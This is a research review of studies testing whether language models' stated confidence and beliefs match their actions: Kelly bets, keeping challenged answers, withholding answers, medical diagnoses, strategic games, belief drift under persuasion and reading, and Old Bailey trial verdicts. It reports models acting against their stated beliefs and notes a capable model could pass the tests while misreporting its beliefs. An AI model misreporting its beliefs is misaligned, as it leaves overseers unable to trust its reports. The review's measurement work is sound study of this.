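Here p is the bettor's probability and m is the market's. The best bet is $18.30, which leaves the bettor with about $122 if the event happens and $82 if it doesn't.

With the logarithmic goal, most models would have been closer to the best bet, on average, if they had bet nothing. Under a more lenient test, a model only has to bet on the event when its own probability is above the market's, and against it when its own is below. No model did this in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs most of the time.

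Pal and colleagues checked whether the models could bet at all by offering them bets on a fair coin at unfair prices. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models bet exactly the right amounts, and every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. They did this even though one of the two worked examples in the printed prompt is wrong. It recommends betting $13.30 against an event priced at 25% that the bettor believes has a 15% chance of happening, when the Kelly bet is $40.

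One likely mistake is to bet on the more probable outcome instead of the underpriced one. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance when the market price implies 70% should bet against it, even though they think it will probably happen. The coin test can't reveal this mistake because neither outcome of a fair coin toss is more probable.

The models' beliefs may also have changed before they bet. The first question left out the market's probability, while the betting prompt included it and told the model to form its own estimate. If a model only moved its first estimate part of the way towards the market's, its bet would shrink but not reverse. A new estimate could reverse the bet by falling on the other side of the market's probability. The direction of the bets was fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 between the two goals, which is consistent with the models making a similar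 new estimate each time and betting on it.

Token probabilities may also be more extreme than the model's estimate, as in the diabetes experiment, and this can reverse the implied bet. If the market probability is 10%, a token probability of 2% implies a bet against the event, while an estimate of 30% implies a bet on it. Written probabilities avoid this problem, but the models often make bets that are inconsistent with those too.

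### Standing by an answer

Pal and colleagues also challenged the models' answers to questions about computer code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. The user replied with a line such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and the researchers recorded whether the model kept its answer.

A challenge like this is evidence against the answer, though it may be weak evidence. Suppose a challenge is four times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. A model that was 95% confident in its answer should then drop to 83%, and one that was 60% confident should drop to 27%. The first model should keep its answer, and the second should switch if there are only two possible answers. Models should therefore keep their confident answers more often than their hesitant ones.

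To test this, Pal and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model kept the answers in that group. A correlation of 1 means that the model always kept answers more often in more confident groups, and 0 means that the two were unrelated. The table shows averages over the four kinds of question.

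| Model | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence from repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not tested |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

These scores reflect only the order of the groups. A model would score 1 even if it kept 50% of its least confident answers and 51% of its most confident ones, as long as the percentages for the groups in between rose in order. The scores also depend heavily on how confidence is measured. On the general-knowledge questions, Llama scored −0.89 with token probabilities and 0.64 with repeated sampling.

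All seven models kept correct answers more often than wrong ones. The difference was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 34 percentage points, and smallest for GPT-4o mini, at 8 points. But GPT-4o mini has the highest score in the table. Its confidence predicted well whether it would keep an answer, although keeping an answer was only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

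*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares how well a model's stated confidence predicts its actions with how well it predicts whether its answers are correct. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions and stated their confidence. They were then shown their answer again and could either give it to a user or withhold it and respond "I don't know". They were not told about this choice until after they had stated their confidence.

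Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 16 AUROC points (chance is 50). For the four models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

This kind of gap would appear even if the stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 60% for half of its answers and 80% for the rest, it is right exactly that often, and it gives the user only the 80% answers. Its confidence then predicts which answers the model gives with an AUROC of 100, but predicts which answers are correct with an AUROC of only 62, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 80% answers are wrong.

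Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities explained. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (49). If the remainder reflected further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both. The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information the model has about its answer. This is doubtful for the reasoning models, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

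The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. Just after the model had answered, and before it learned that it could withhold the answer, a linear readout predicted whether it would do so with an AUROC of 94 and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 66. Kumaran then found the direction in the activations that separated high from low stated confidence, removed what it shared with the direction for token probabilities, and shifted the activations along the remaining direction while the model was choosing. Shifting them towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Shifting them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already withheld only about 15% of its answers.

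This shows that an internal state connected with stated confidence can affect the choice, but not that the stated number itself does, which Kumaran doesn't claim. The experiment covers only one model, because the two directions were too similar to separate in another model, Gemma 3 27B.

Deciding whether to answer is much like stating one's confidence a second time, while betting also requires comparing that confidence with a price. This may be why confidence predicted the decision in Kumaran's experiment but predicted bets poorly in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

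A model can act in line with its stated confidence and still misjudge the evidence if something else affects both its confidence and its actions. Suppose a report's formal tone raises the probability a model assigns to a claim from 50% to 80% and leads the model to act on the claim. The action fits the stated belief, but if formal reports are no more reliable than informal ones, the tone should not have affected either.

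### Diagnoses when the stakes are unknown

Researchers usually don't know how a model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues designed two tests that don't require knowing this. They tested three 2025 models, GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on 200 cases from each of four diagnostic tasks. Two tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

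The first test is whether the model's action contains information about the patient that its stated probability leaves out. This would be true if, for example, the model gives two groups of patients a 40% chance of having a disease but diagnoses it only in the first group, and that group turns out to have it more often.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but by different amounts. Using the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5 to 6% for the other models. The reduction was 16% on the heart disease task and 2% on the fever task.

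Random variation may account for some of this. If a stated probability is a noisy measure of the model's underlying belief, an action from a separate conversation is a second noisy measure of it. Two measures predict the outcome better than one, so the model would fail the test even if its statement and its action came from the same belief.

The second test checks whether a model's choices move consistently towards actions that suit sick patients as its stated probability rises. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. In another six, the results were compatible with no movement between some levels of probability. In the last, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task, the choices sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

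The tests allow any preferences that depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the condition. With other preferences, a model that reports its beliefs accurately can still fail. For example, a model may diagnose older patients more readily than younger ones at the same stated probability because it gives more weight to a missed diagnosis in older patients. If it also underestimates their risk, its actions will predict the disease better than its stated probabilities alone. Yamin and colleagues need this restriction because preferences that depended on every detail of a case could explain any pattern of choices.

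Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the beliefs it states. A model that gave random probabilities and took random actions would pass the first test, and a capable model could pass both while misreporting its beliefs. The tests also compare beliefs and actions for fixed information, so they don't show whether the two change together when new evidence arrives.

### Games with stated payoffs

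*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested three models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) in a game where they chose between actions A and B against an opponent who played each action with a fixed probability. The prompt gave the exact payoff of each outcome and the opponent's earlier moves. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs about the opponent, and also trained a linear readout to extract those beliefs from the models' activations.

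Always taking the action with the highest expected payoff under the model's decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The same pattern held for beliefs that the models stated in words. For Llama, acting on the decoded belief would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement over its own play.

The 95% figure overstates the problem because it compares the best action with all the probabilities the model gave to its actions. A model that chose the best action 99% of the time would still count as falling short. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's own play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice. According to the study, counting only each model's most probable action led to the same conclusion.

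Poor play can also have causes other than a failure to use beliefs. Because the payoffs were random, one action is better in half of all games whatever the opponent does. In the game printed in the study, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's action, and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. Choosing A would be a mistake, but a player could avoid it without any belief about the opponent.

Models' preference for the label A explains part of their poor play. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, models often gave it a probability above 90%, but they gave B a much lower probability when B was best. When the researchers relabelled the actions, the preference followed the letter A. In a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

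Another version of the game suggests that models can act on evidence without forming the belief that researchers measure. The models had to work out which of two types of opponent they faced, and the researchers made this harder in three steps. In the hardest version, the readout identified the type least accurately, but the larger models chose the best action most often. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type.

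Llama's updates about the opponent's type became less coherent as a game went on, and they also became too small. The study doesn't compare these updates with changes in the model's moves, so it can't show whether the moves became less responsive too.

### When conversation and reading change both

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of changes in stated belief and changes in action. The researchers recorded a model's stance on a question and an action that implied a stance, such as choosing a vegan restaurant. They measured both again after the model debated the question with another model, received another model's attempts at persuasion, read long texts or did online research. The debates and persuasion covered moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns, while the reading and research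 covered politics.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the stance and the action changed, in that order. The persuasion column covers attempts that relied on relevant facts, which come closest to ordinary evidence.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 and 41 | 73 and 43 | 14 and 10 | 2 and 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 and 40 | 27 and 38 | 18 and 18 | 11 and 15 |
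| gpt-oss-120b | 24 and 18 | 24 and 19 | 7 and 16 | 5 and 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 and 24 | 38 and 25 | 12 and 9 | 10 and 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13 and 26 | 10 and 24 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27 and 23 | 11 and 25 |

Stated beliefs changed more often than actions in 11 of the 20 comparisons, and actions changed more often in the other nine. Someone who monitored only stated beliefs would expect too many changes in GPT-5's actions during persuasion and too few in Gemini 2.5 Pro's during research. Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that changes in behaviour align with changes in stated belief, but in their results section they describe the two as partly misaligned.

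These totals don't show whether stance and action changed on the same questions. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stance on 73% of questions and its action on 43%, so it changed both on between 16% and 43% of questions. If the two changes were unrelated, it would have changed both on about 31%. Claude Sonnet 4's totals are compatible with it never changing both on the same question.

Counting reversals also doesn't show how much a belief changed. Geng and colleagues separately asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's agreement moved against its original position by an average of 29 points after debate and by the same amount after factual persuasion, but its stance reversed in 55% of cases after debate and 73% after persuasion.

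During persuasion, models' stances changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the style of persuasion affected stances but had no detectable effect on actions. Some of the changes in action may be random, since a model can choose differently when it faces the same choice twice.

The changes in stance may also have depended little on evidence. For some of the political texts, Geng and colleagues replaced the sentences most relevant to each question with a placeholder. Grok 4 changed its stance in 90% of cases after reading the original conservative texts and in 83 to 90% of cases after reading the altered ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that a text's general framing mattered more than its specific information.

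### Verdicts as the evidence arrives

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models act as the court in criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey (1674 to 1913). The models received evidence in three rounds and decided whether to convict after each one. The evidence that most favoured the prosecution came first in some trials and last in others.

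Models convicted more often when the prosecution's strongest evidence came first. After the first round, GPT-5, when told to follow Bayes' rule, convicted 87% of the time if that evidence came first and 22% if it came last. A difference at this stage is partly reasonable, because the court has seen different evidence under each ordering. Only a difference after the final round, when the court has seen all the evidence, is clearly an effect of order.

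Cheng and colleagues also asked models for the probability of guilt in trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. The larger models' answers correlated moderately with posteriors calculated from the strength of each piece, as labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. The main results don't show whether a larger change in a model's stated probability made it more likely to change its verdict.

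The instructions about updating offer a less direct comparison. Cheng and colleagues told some models to move only part of the way from a reference belief to the Bayesian posterior. When the strongest evidence came first, this cautious instruction lowered GPT-5's first-round conviction rate from 87% to 26%. It did not lower gpt-oss-120b's rate, which was 94% with the Bayesian instruction and 98% with the cautious one. The margins of error imply that the rates come from different numbers of trials, so the comparison is rough.

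The verdicts also depend on a standard of proof. In this game, a correct verdict is worth the same whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so the court should convict if guilt is more likely than not. A model that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt might acquit even when it puts the probability of guilt at 80%. A low conviction rate could therefore mean that the model judges the evidence to be weak or that it applies a stricter standard.

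Bets would allow a direct comparison of stated belief and action, because the size of a bet can reveal the probability a model acts on, as well as whether it is above or below the market's. If a model follows the Kelly criterion and bets a share f of its money on an event with market probability m, its implied belief is m + f(1 − m). Suppose a model reads a new trial while the market's probability stays at 30%. It raises its stated probability from 40% to 70% and its bet from $21 to $36 out of $100. The bets imply beliefs of about 45% and 55%, so the model's stated belief rose by 5.4 dB, but the belief implied by its bets rose by only about 1.7 dB.

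### How asking for confidence changes behaviour

To compare a model's belief with its actions, researchers have to ask the model what it believes, and asking can change how it acts. Yamin and colleagues note that experiments on people have the same problem, and they used separate conversations to avoid it.

To test the effect, Pal and colleagues told their three open-weight models to end each answer with a confidence percentage. With this instruction, the models' willingness to keep an answer followed their confidence more closely when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, and scores rose by 0.13 to 0.25. When they measured it by token probabilities, the score rose for Mistral Small but fell for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

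The improvement may not have come from stating a number. Telling the models to answer briefly and without step-by-step reasoning raised Gemma's sampling score by 0.24, almost as much as asking for confidence did. Telling them to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the rest helped Llama and Gemma but not Mistral.

Huang and colleagues (2026) found that asking models for their confidence affected how well they resisted persuasion. A model that has just reported its confidence may therefore respond to a challenge differently than it would when simply answering a user. Testing belief and decision in separate conversations avoids this effect but adds random variation, so researchers need to repeat both tests several times for each case.
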